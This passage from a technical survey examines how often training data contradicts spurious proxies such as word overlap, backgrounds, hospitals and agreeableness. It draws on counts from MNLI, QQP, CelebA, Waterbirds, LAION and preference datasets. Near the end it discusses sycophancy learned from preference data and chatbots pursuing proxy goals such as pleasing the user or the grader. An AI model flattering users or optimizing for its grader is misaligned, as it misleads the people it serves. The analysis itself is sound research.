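More label noise slows the accumulation of evidence but doesn't stop it. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong at random, each separating example contributes (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η) nats on average. At η = 20% that is 0.83 nats, so the learner needs about 17 separating examples to overcome million-to-one odds. At 40% it is 0.08 nats, so the learner needs about 170.

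So a tiny α is no obstacle in principle. A learner that adds up evidence and has only these two rules to choose from would drop the grass rule after a handful of contradictions, though real learners have many more rules to choose from.

### A proxy with a list of exceptions

A learner could keep the grass rule and memorize the exceptions, which amounts to the rule "cow if there is grass, except in pictures 17, 402 and so on". Suppose for now that the labels contain no mistakes. The cow rule and the grass rule with its list of exceptions then both fit every training example, so their likelihoods are equal again and their relative probability depends only on the prior. A common prior favours rules with short descriptions, with each extra bit halving a rule's probability.

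With two possible labels, the list only has to identify which of the n pictures are exceptions. The number of bits this takes is about

n [α log₂(1/α) + (1 − α) log₂(1/(1 − α))]

For α = 0.1% this comes to 0.0114n bits, or 11.4 bits per exception. The list takes about 114 bits at 10,000 examples, 11,400 at a million and 1.14 million at 100 million. The cow rule has a fixed length. If it is 100,000 bits longer than the grass rule, then the grass rule plus its list is shorter than the cow rule at 10,000 examples and at a million, but much longer at 100 million. The two are equally long at about 8.8 million examples, when the list has about 8,800 exceptions. With α = 0.01%, each exception takes 14.7 bits and the two are equally long at about 68 million examples.

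The figure of 100,000 bits is invented for illustration, and the crossover moves in proportion to it. At 1,000 bits, 88 exceptions would be enough. Training a neural network also does not select for the shortest description, and the size of the network's weights is a closer measure of complexity than a number of bits. But the example shows how the same α can leave a proxy in place at one dataset size and remove it at another. More data from the same distribution helps here because memorizing the exceptions one at a time eventually takes more bits than learning the rule that explains them all.

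Label noise reduces the number of bits a learner needs to account for each example that contradicts the proxy. If 5% of labels are wrong anyway, the learner can treat a cow on sand as one more labeling mistake, which takes 2.65 nats, or 3.8 bits, instead of the 11.4 bits for an entry in the list. The crossover then moves to about 26,000 separating examples, or 26 million examples in all. The ideal learner above needed only five or six because million-to-one odds correspond to 20 bits. The number of separating examples needed depends heavily on how much harder the intended rule is for the learner to represent than the proxy.

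A learner that fits every label, including the mistaken ones, needs a list of exceptions under either rule. Among a million pictures, about 50,000 labels contradict the cow rule and 50,900 contradict the grass rule, so the cow rule's list is about 900 entries shorter. That difference keeps growing with n, but it is never more than about 2% of the list.

### A worst-case bound on learning from the minority

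In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) drop the assumption that the learner has a short list of candidate rules. They ask how well any method can do when the training set has n_maj examples from a majority group and n_min from a minority group, and the test set draws equally from both. The method has access to each training example's group. The input x is a single number between 0 and 1, and the label y is +1 or −1.

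They measure *excess error*, the test error minus that of the best possible classifier, and take the best method's average excess error on the least favourable distribution. The distributions must be smooth, meaning that the relevant probabilities cannot change faster than x does, but the method may assume nothing else about them.

In the first of two settings, *label shift*, the groups are the two classes, and one class is simply more common in training. Chatterji and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess error is at least

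1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

whatever the value of n_maj. With unlimited majority examples, a learner would know exactly how common each input is in the majority class. To choose a label, it must also know whether that input is more or less common in the minority class, and only minority examples provide this.

The other setting, *group-covariate shift*, is closer to the cow problem. The correct label for a given input is the same in both groups (or has the same probabilities), but the groups tend to contain different inputs. The bound depends on their overlap τ, which is 0 if they share no inputs and 1 if they have the same distribution:

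1 / (200 · (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3))

When the groups don't overlap (τ = 0), the bound doesn't depend on n_maj. If one group's inputs all lie below 0.5 and the other's all lie above it, labels from the lower half give very little information about the upper half. Majority examples lower the bound as overlap increases. For a million examples of which 1,000 are in the minority, raising τ from 0 to 0.1 increases the sum inside the brackets from 2,000 to about 102,000, which makes the bound 3.7 times lower. The effect of the majority count is negligible only if τ is well below n_min/n_maj, which is about 0.001 here.

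These bounds don't imply that actual errors will be large, because their constants are so small. At n_min = 1,000, the label-shift bound is less than 0.02 percentage points. But Chatterji and colleagues also show that a simple method achieves the same rate, up to a constant factor. It keeps all the minority examples and only an equal number of randomly chosen majority examples. It then divides the range of x into about n_min^(1/3) equal bins and predicts the more common label in each bin.

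The cube root comes from balancing two errors when choosing the number of bins, K. Using more bins reduces the error from grouping inputs that need different answers, which is about 1/K, but it leaves fewer examples in each bin, so the error due to chance, about √(K/n_min), grows. The two errors are equal when K³ = n_min, and each is then about n_min^(−1/3). With 1,000 minority examples, this means about 10 bins with 100 minority examples each, if the examples are evenly spread.

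At fixed α, ten times as much data means ten times as many minority examples, which divides the bound by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data, and dividing it by ten takes a thousand times as much. With d input dimensions instead of one, the same compromise gives a rate of n_min^(−1/(d+2)), so at d = 10, ten times as much data would lower the error by only about 17%.

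Photographs have far more than ten dimensions, but classifiers learn them faster than this would suggest because photographs have structure that the theorem ignores. A cow on sand shares no exact image with a cow on grass, so the formal overlap is practically zero, but the cows look alike. A network that already represents cows can use what it learned on grass to classify cows on sand. Chatterji and colleagues accept this and conclude that a method must use such structure to beat the bound. The Bayesian learner above is at the other extreme. It starts with only two candidate rules, so it needs only a few examples to decide between them. Real cases probably lie in between, depending on how much the learner's existing representations narrow the alternatives.

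To check the theory on neural networks, the team used cat and dog photographs from CIFAR10, a standard set of small labelled images. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, used 80% of these for training and the rest for validation, and tested on 1,000 of each animal. They gave the rarer class extra weight in training. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both at the original five-to-one ratio, as more data from the same distribution would, was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone. These results fit the theory for label shift. They do not test group-covariate shift, because the rare group was a class and the experiment involved no background or other proxy.

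Hackstein and Bender found similar results with ordinary training. On the task of telling whether a celebrity is smiling, a network trained on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms) of 77.2%. Tripling only the negatives lowered the score to 74.9%, while doubling both classes raised it to 84.5%. The same pattern appeared on another face task and on the Camelyon17 images. But when they balanced the classes within each training batch, tripling the negatives raised the scores on the two face tasks by 3.7 and 2.1 points, so adding majority examples can sometimes help.

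Evidence against the proxy can also grow much faster than in the worst case. *ColoredMNIST* is a set of handwritten digits whose colours are misleading clues to their labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on digits from a shifted distribution rose from 69.0% with 500 training examples to 90.0% with 2,000. A comparison model given only grey digits rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. About half of the first model's 21-point gain therefore matches the gain made without colour, and the rest narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to 3. A cube-root law would have predicted a gap of about 8 points. Colour is a very simple proxy, though, and 2,000 examples is a small dataset.

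### Repeated and mislabelled examples

These calculations assume that the examples are independent. If a developer turns a million pictures into 100 million by copying each one 100 times, the dataset contains 100,000 separating examples, but only 1,000 different ones. The evidence is still about 2,650 nats rather than 265,000, because each copy repeats its original's label, including any mistake. In the exception-list example, one entry can cover every copy of a picture, so duplication doesn't bring the crossover closer.

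Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the cows on sand come in sets of 50, each set from one photographer's afternoon at the beach. With α = 0.1%, a dataset of 10,000 still has 10 separating pictures on average, but an average of only 0.2 sets. The chance of having no separating pictures rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 82%, and a 95% chance of at least one set requires about 150,000 pictures instead of 3,000. Even then, the pictures in a set share the same beach and perhaps the same cow, so a network could fit all 50 by recognizing that beach.

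Label mistakes often outnumber separating examples. With 5% of labels wrong and α = 0.1%, a million pictures contain 50,000 mistakes and 1,000 separating examples. Mistakes on ordinary pictures cancel out when a learner compares the cow and grass rules directly, but they are a problem for anyone who looks for separating examples by collecting the pictures that a grass-based classifier gets wrong. Fewer than 2% of those pictures (950 of 50,900) are correctly labelled separating examples. More data from the same source increases both numbers without changing the percentage, but cleaning the labels would raise it.

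### Each proxy needs its own contradictions

A picture of a cow on sand with a fence behind it contradicts the grass rule but fits the fence rule. Each proxy has its own α and its own separating examples, and a learner can combine proxies into a rule that fails less often than any one of them.

Suppose grass, a fence and a barn each give the wrong answer on 0.1% of pictures, independently. A rule that follows the majority of the three fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens on about 3 pictures in a million. A dataset of a million pictures therefore has about 1,000 separating examples for each single proxy but only about three for the majority rule. With 10,000 pictures, there is a 97% chance that none contradicts the majority rule. A dataset can thus contain plenty of evidence against each proxy people have checked but almost none against the combination. If the proxies tend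 to fail in the same pictures, as they would on a beach, the majority rule fails more often and is easier to detect.

Dataset designers often try to remove proxies by *balancing* the data, so that a feature appears equally often with each label. Some add examples. For each question about an image, for example, the question-answering dataset VQA2.0 adds a second image for which the same question has a different answer, so any rule that answers from the question alone gets at least one of the two wrong. Others filter out examples that are easy for an existing model.

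Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset cannot remove every misleading correlation. Their toy dataset has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still score perfectly by memorizing word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

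Balancing the pairs as well would require each pair to appear equally often with both labels. But the meaning of these reviews depends on how the words combine, so this would remove the information that the model should learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, so balancing the pair leaves nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves no learnable signal. Balancing combinations is also difficult in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible triples.

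They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones. They doubt this would be desirable, because many correlations that fail in some contexts are sensible defaults in others. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had learned no such defaults would understand less. They accept that partial balancing can improve generalization.

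As evidence of an arms race, they list benchmarks that designers had filtered against existing models and that larger models solved within a year or two. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation for a text, the best score rose from 47% to 93%. They interpret these gains as larger models finding subtler correlations. The scores alone can't establish that, because they would also rise if models had become better at the intended task.

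The impossibility result applies to balancing, which makes a feature completely uninformative. Separating examples can provide evidence against a proxy while leaving it informative. At α = 0.1%, grass still predicts cows almost perfectly, but the cow rule predicts them better, and the Bayesian learner needed only that difference. A dataset can therefore contain evidence against many proxies and their combinations without losing the information that makes the intended rule learnable, although it may have to be very large to contradict the rarest combinations even once.

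## How many separating examples real datasets contain

Most of the calculations above used an invented α of 0.1%. Few researchers have counted separating examples in real data, but the share is close to 0.1% in two of the most studied language datasets.

### Sentence pairs and question pairs

MultiNLI, or MNLI, has about 393,000 training pairs of sentences for *natural language inference*, the task on which D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of BERT. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and its label is entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. A well-known proxy is word overlap, which predicts entailment if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by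 the judge", the rule still predicts entailment, which is now wrong.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, which makes α about 0.07%. But the rule applies only to those 2,419 pairs, and it is wrong on 10.8% of them. A learner that tracked the rule's accuracy where it applies would find that error rate, but one that looked only at average accuracy could gain less than a tenth of a percentage point by correcting the rule.

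Narrower versions of the rule have fewer exceptions. If the hypothesis must be an unbroken run of words from the premise, 72 pairs contradict the rule. If it must also be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, 58 do.

In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add a second rule that such a negation means contradiction. The two rules together leave only 128 exceptions, or 0.03% of the dataset. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the scarcity comes from crowdsourcing rather than from any one kind of text, since MNLI covers several genres. If so, collecting more pairs in the same way would barely change α.

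A second count of MNLI gave a higher total. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 pairs labelled contradiction or neutral in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise. That puts α at about 0.18%. The two counts use similar criteria, so the difference probably comes from details such as whether a neutral pair counts as an exception, whether "actors" matches "actor", and whether a word that occurs twice in the hypothesis must occur twice in the premise. This leaves α for word overlap in MNLI uncertain by a factor of nearly three, even though the dataset is public and the proxy is simple. When Tu and colleagues tracked such pairs during training, they used a looser threshold of 80% overlap, which includes still more pairs.

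Because MNLI contains so few exceptions, McCoy and colleagues generated their own for HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the test on which the copies of BERT differed so widely. HANS covers the overlap rule and its two narrower versions. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, and produced 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs are therefore separating examples. They chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, so that a model could not get the answer from the absurdity of a hypothesis. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical construction the test requires. Models trained on MNLI mostly failed on the half that contradicts the rules.

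Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has about 364,000 pairs of questions, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. The proxy is to call them paraphrases if they have exactly the same words, in any order. This works for "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs on which it fails, again about 0.07% of the dataset.

PAWS is the matching test set for QQP. Its pairs were made by swapping words within sentences, or by translating sentences into another language and back, to get high word overlap with different meanings. One pair consists of "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The version built from Quora questions has 677 test pairs. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. The exceptions in QQP may therefore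 be harder to learn from than those in MNLI, so equal values of α need not mean equally useful evidence.

A different proxy in the same dataset can have a very different α. Crowdworkers writing contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a negation word in the hypothesis suggests the contradiction label. Sagawa and colleagues grouped MNLI examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contained any of four such words. The smallest group in their training split, entailed hypotheses with a negation word, had 1,521 of 206,175 examples, or 0.74%. That is four times the higher estimate for word overlap, even without counting neutral pairs with negation words, which also contradict the proxy.

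### Image benchmarks

Many of the worst-group results in this field come from two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the proxy. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. Dark-haired women also contradict a rule that equates women with blond hair, but they are more common. The scarce examples are therefore the ones that contradict a one-sided proxy, "men are not blond".

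Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, using oceans and lakes for water and two kinds of forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of the 4,795 training images is about 240 separating examples, of which 56 are waterbirds on land and the rest are landbirds on water. Papers often quote only the 56, because worst-group accuracy usually depends on the smallest group.

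Researchers who develop methods for removing proxies ("debiasing") also set α by hand. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives exact counts for four benchmarks made this way, with nominal shares between 0.5% and 5%. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces as young or old, and most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. In Dogs & Cats, the proxy is the animal's colour, and in BAR (biased action recognition) it is the background of the action.

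| Dataset | Training examples | Proxy | Separating examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, as McCoy and colleagues count | 393,000 | word overlap means entailment | 261 | 0.07% |
| MNLI, as Tu and colleagues count | 393,000 | word overlap means entailment | 727 | 0.18% |
| QQP | 364,000 | same words mean paraphrase | 247 | 0.07% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | men are not blond | 1,387 | 0.85% |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | background gives the type of bird | about 240 | 5% |
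| Colored MNIST | 55,000 | colour gives the digit | 249 to 2,449 | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| BFFHQ | 19,200 | gender gives the age group | 96 to 960 | 0.5% to 5% |
| Dogs & Cats | 8,117 to 8,489 | colour gives the animal | 80 to 452 | 1% to 5.3% |
| BAR | 1,775 to 1,846 | background gives the action | 14 to 85 | 0.8% to 4.6% |

Waterbirds and QQP have nearly the same number of separating examples, but α is over 70 times higher in Waterbirds. The tasks are too different, though, for this comparison to show whether the count or the share matters more.

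The debiasing benchmarks also have a larger share of separating examples than the two language datasets. Even at their lowest setting, α is nearly three times the higher estimate for MNLI. The exception is the original BAR training set, which had no separating examples. Lee and colleagues later rebuilt it to include some.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about the effect of adding more data from the same distribution, because researchers increase α and the number of separating examples together. In Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, they keep the total fixed and replace ordinary examples with separating ones, while in Dogs & Cats and BAR they keep the ordinary examples fixed and add separating ones. If a model does better at 5% than at 0.5%, changing the mixture helped, but the result doesn't show whether ten times as much data at 0.5% would have done as well.

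### Counting in web-scale data

Researchers count words in captions instead of looking at pictures when a dataset has hundreds of millions of images. LAION-400M, for example, has 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text and can then classify a picture by choosing the label that fits best.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, removed very common words such as "the" from the captions, reduced the others to their dictionary forms and kept those that occur more than 10,000 times. This left 21,718 words, which can form about 236 million pairs. For each pair they computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

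PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the probability of word a, and p(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

Suppose "cow" is in 100,000 of the 400 million captions and "beach" is in 4 million. If the two words occurred independently, about 1,000 captions would contain both. If only 100 do, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.1, and the PMI is about −2.3, using natural logarithms. Only 0.1% of the captions containing "cow" would then also contain "beach". Like α, the PMI would stay the same if the dataset grew tenfold with data from the same source.

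To test whether these figures predict errors, Qu and Xie generated 200,000 synthetic images, each showing the object CLIP had to classify and a second object. The pairs covered the whole range of PMI, including some that never occurred together in a caption. Accuracy rose almost linearly with PMI (r = 0.97), and it was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the most associated pairs than for the 5% with the least. PMI corrects for how common each word is, so rare objects alone don't explain the gap. Across four models trained on the same data, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

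The effect was weaker but still clear in real photographs. With a small picture of a second object pasted into each photograph, the correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on new combinations in this format cut the gap to 1 point on unseen edited photographs, but made little difference on the synthetic images.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected test images and captions whose objects had all appeared in the training data, but never all together. CLIP models matched captions to images about as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones, but did slightly worse on the new combinations when matching images to captions. Performance on the new combinations was predictable from how often each individual object had appeared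 in the training data.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Wiedemer and colleagues call a combination of three objects new even if every pair within it is common. Their test also counts a match as correct if the right item is among the top ten, while the 14-point gap concerns the model's first choice when another object competes with the right one. Together, the results suggest that CLIP learns objects partly independently of what they usually appear with. It may therefore recognize a cow on a beach even if no training picture shows one, though unusual pairings still make mistakes more likely. A co-occurrence count of zero is thus not the same as α = 0 for a proxy, because pictures of cows in streets or barns can also separate cows from grass.

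Captions are also a rough guide to what images contain. Someone who photographs a cow in a meadow may write "our new cow" and not mention the grass. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if its name was in the caption and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. This excludes objects that only the caption mentions, but it still misses objects that the caption leaves out. In their test data, between 89% and 98% of samples counted as new combinations when the task started from images, compared with 17% to 44% when it started from captions. They attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Many proxies are found in backgrounds, where caption counts are least reliable.

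### When merging sources adds data but not exceptions

Developers often enlarge a dataset by merging several smaller ones. The result looks more varied, but each source may always pair its own task with its own surroundings.

Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed a widely used selection of 27 of its sub-datasets. A numerical comparison of their images and instructions found that each sub-dataset was far less varied than standard image datasets, and that the images of different sub-datasets hardly overlapped. A robot model can therefore identify the source laboratory from the camera angle or background, and use that to predict the task.

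Three models trained on the collection behaved as if they had learned this. In a simulated scene, the researchers told them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another. In a second test, the team fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave a real robot running the model the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

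Xing and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let u be what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the viewpoint. Two equally large sub-datasets share no values of u or v, and within each one u and v are independent. Knowing v then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, which is one bit of information about u. Dividing this by the average entropy of u and v gives a normalized measure of their association:

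4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each has a single instruction and a single viewpoint, C is zero and the association is 1. With four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is two bits, so C = 8 and the association falls to one third. The number of episodes does not enter the formula, so recording each demonstration a hundred more times would change nothing.

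This measure can improve while α stays at zero. Even with four viewpoints per laboratory, no episode combines one laboratory's viewpoint with the other's instruction, so "use the viewpoint to decide which laboratory's tasks to consider" remains a perfectly correlated proxy. More variety within each source may make that proxy harder to learn, but examples that contradict it require overlap between sources. In Xing and colleagues' second result, which covers overlap, the upper limit on the association falls to zero when the two sub-datasets share all their values of u and v. To create overlap, one laboratory would have to film some of the other's tasks or use its camera positions.

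Merging datasets can even create a proxy that neither had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared networks trained on one hospital's data with networks trained on two hospitals' data, and tested both on data from the same two hospitals. Adding the second hospital made the training data more like the test data, but it lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons. When they held the total number of images fixed, the figure was 51%, so part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

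The likely cause is that hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Edema (fluid in the lungs) appears in 26% of the 192,000 images in CheXpert and 1.2% of the 100,000 in PadChest. Within either dataset, every image comes from the same hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict disease. In the merged set, the rule "an image from PadChest shows no edema" is correct for almost 99% of PadChest images. The exceptions are the roughly 1,200 PadChest images that do show edema, which make up 0.4% of the merged data.

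Networks can pick up such a cue easily, because X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease often represented images in a way that perfectly separated hospitals, even hospitals absent from training. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on images that a hospital-based guess would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, which is hard to explain unless the networks were relying on the hospital. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see.

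### Preference data, and goals rather than features

Chatbot developers often train on *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers. Recent counts suggest that separating examples are common in this data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, which score answers in place of people. When only one answer used list formatting, people chose the one without it 34.5% of the time. When only one answer was heavy with jargon, they chose the one with less jargon 45.6% of the time. These percentages cover only the pairs that differ on the feature, but they are still hundreds of times higher than the overlap figures for MNLI.

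The goal with the closest thing to a count of separating examples is agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three datasets of human choices endorsed the user's claims.

| Dataset | Pairs | More agreeable answer chosen | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer chosen |
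|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The last column amounts to about 4,500, 2,500 and 4,700 pairs that contradict the rule "choose whichever answer agrees more". When the two answers differ in agreeableness, the rule fails 41% to 48% of the time. The Community Alignment pairs are not independent, because they come from people choosing among four answers. The grader also makes mistakes; it matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

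The totals also combine pairs in which the user is right with pairs in which the user is wrong. Agreement is appropriate when the user is right, so the pairs in which the user is wrong are the most informative, but in those pairs people may prefer the answer that agrees. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. A dataset can therefore contain many pairs in which the less agreeable answer won, but few that reward correcting a mistaken user.

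Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also examined earlier stages of training. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations associated with sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and measured how strongly training datasets activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all collections of example answers to imitate, rather than preference data. This helps locate the source of the behaviour, but average activation does not measure the separating fraction. Two datasets could have the same average even if one contained thousands of examples of politely correcting a user and the other contained none.

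Nearly all these counts also require someone to name the proxy first. *UNMASK* partly avoids this by searching for features that predict the label. On a benchmark of human preferences, it found that length and formatting were predictive. In the safety questions, it found a type of apologetic refusal that predicted the label perfectly. On one subset, though, none of its 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean either that the subset had no shortcuts or that it had only ones those features could not express.

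A proxy with one name, such as gender, may cover several cues. Lee and colleagues trained copies of a network on faces where gender was the proxy, and different copies relied on different cues, such as the lips or the hairstyle. A photograph of a young man with long hair is a separating example if the proxy is gender, but not if the network's proxy is long hair.

Separating examples are also harder to count for goals than for features. For a feature such as grass, one only has to check whether the feature and the label disagree. For a goal, one has to work out what a system pursuing the proxy would do in each training situation and whether the reward would differ. In CoinRun, the position of the coin is enough to work this out. For a chatbot whose goal might be to be correct, to please the user or to please whoever grades it, someone has to judge every conversation, including what the user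 and the grader believed.

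## Whether ordinary training uses the rare examples

MNLI has only a few hundred exceptions to the word-overlap rule, so a network could get them all wrong and barely raise its average loss. Tu and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such exceptions by deleting them and retraining.

### Deleting the exceptions

They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa, and a copy of BERT that started from random weights. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but learned from about ten times as much text. They trained each model for 20 passes (epochs) through its training set. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, on each task's ordinary test data and on the matching challenge set.

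| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

A model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50% on HANS, because the rule is right for half the pairs. All the pretrained models scored above 50%, but the network without pretraining did not.

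Pretraining alone might have taught these models enough grammar to ignore word overlap. To check, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and deleted increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random pairs. Deleting random pairs left HANS accuracy unchanged, but deleting high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. After they had deleted 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, though RoBERTa large did slightly better than the others.

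If pretraining alone had caused the gains on HANS, they would have remained after the high-overlap pairs were deleted. The models must have learned from those pairs, and pretraining helped them generalize from a small number of them.

The experiment shows less precisely how small that number was. The deleted 6.4% was about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Many of the deleted pairs had only partial overlap and contradict a looser version of the rule. The deletion also lowered the combined share of neutral and contradiction labels from about 67% to 64%, which random deletion does not do, but this change seems too small to explain a fall to chance.

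Deleting rare examples from QQP, the question-pair dataset, gives a tighter estimate of their effect. Tu and colleagues trained BERT base on QQP together with three inference datasets: MNLI, the similar SNLI, and HANS. This raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then deleted 228 QQP pairs that had the same words but different meanings, and accuracy fell to 38.2%. Deleting 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. So 0.06% of QQP accounted for most of the gain on PAWS, while accuracy on ordinary QQP questions stayed at 91.3% throughout.

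Deleting the 727 exceptions from MNLI instead did little more harm than deleting 727 random MNLI pairs (44.3% versus 45.0%). The additional datasets therefore seem to have helped mainly by helping the model learn more from the exceptions already in QQP. Data from another source can apparently make existing separating examples more useful without adding new ones.

### Some patterns need more examples

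Without the additional datasets, every model scored near 40% on PAWS, which is worse than guessing. Larger models and more pretraining made little difference, even though QQP's 247 exceptions make up about the same share of its data as MNLI's exceptions do by the lower count.

Tu and colleagues suspected that the PAWS pattern was harder to learn. They trained models on 11,990 pairs from PAWS, and separately on the same number from HANS. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach about 90% even with the full training set. Even if all 247 exceptions in QQP resembled PAWS pairs, QQP would contain only about 2% as many such pairs as that training set.

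HANS is easy to learn partly because its sentences come from a few templates that a network can learn to recognize. In PAWS, a model has to track which word belongs to which part of the sentence to recognize that a swap changes the meaning, and accuracy fell as sentences became longer and more deeply nested.

Results within HANS support the same conclusion. About 85% of the 727 exceptions in MNLI contradict the general overlap rule rather than its two narrower versions. BERT base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests the general rule, but 59.1% on the part about complete grammatical units and 52.7% on the part about unbroken runs of words. The narrower versions may also be harder to unlearn, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference.

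Warstadt and colleagues controlled how many separating sentences to include. They used shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, or about 10, 30 and 100 of the roughly 10,000 training sentences per task. In one task, the grammatical rule was whether a sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, and the superficial rule was whether it was in title case. The public version of RoBERTa used the grammatical rule after training with 10 separating sentences. Versions pretrained on 100 million or a billion words did so reliably only with 100. The version pretrained on a million words never used the grammatical rule, although it eventually stopped using the title-case rule. When the superficial rule was sentence length, most models used the grammatical rule without any separating sentences.

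*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes a more general result by Lovering and colleagues. They found that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how easily the pretrained model can extract it, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides. So 200 examples that separate a proxy from the intended goal may be ample for one proxy and far too few for another.

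### Longer training

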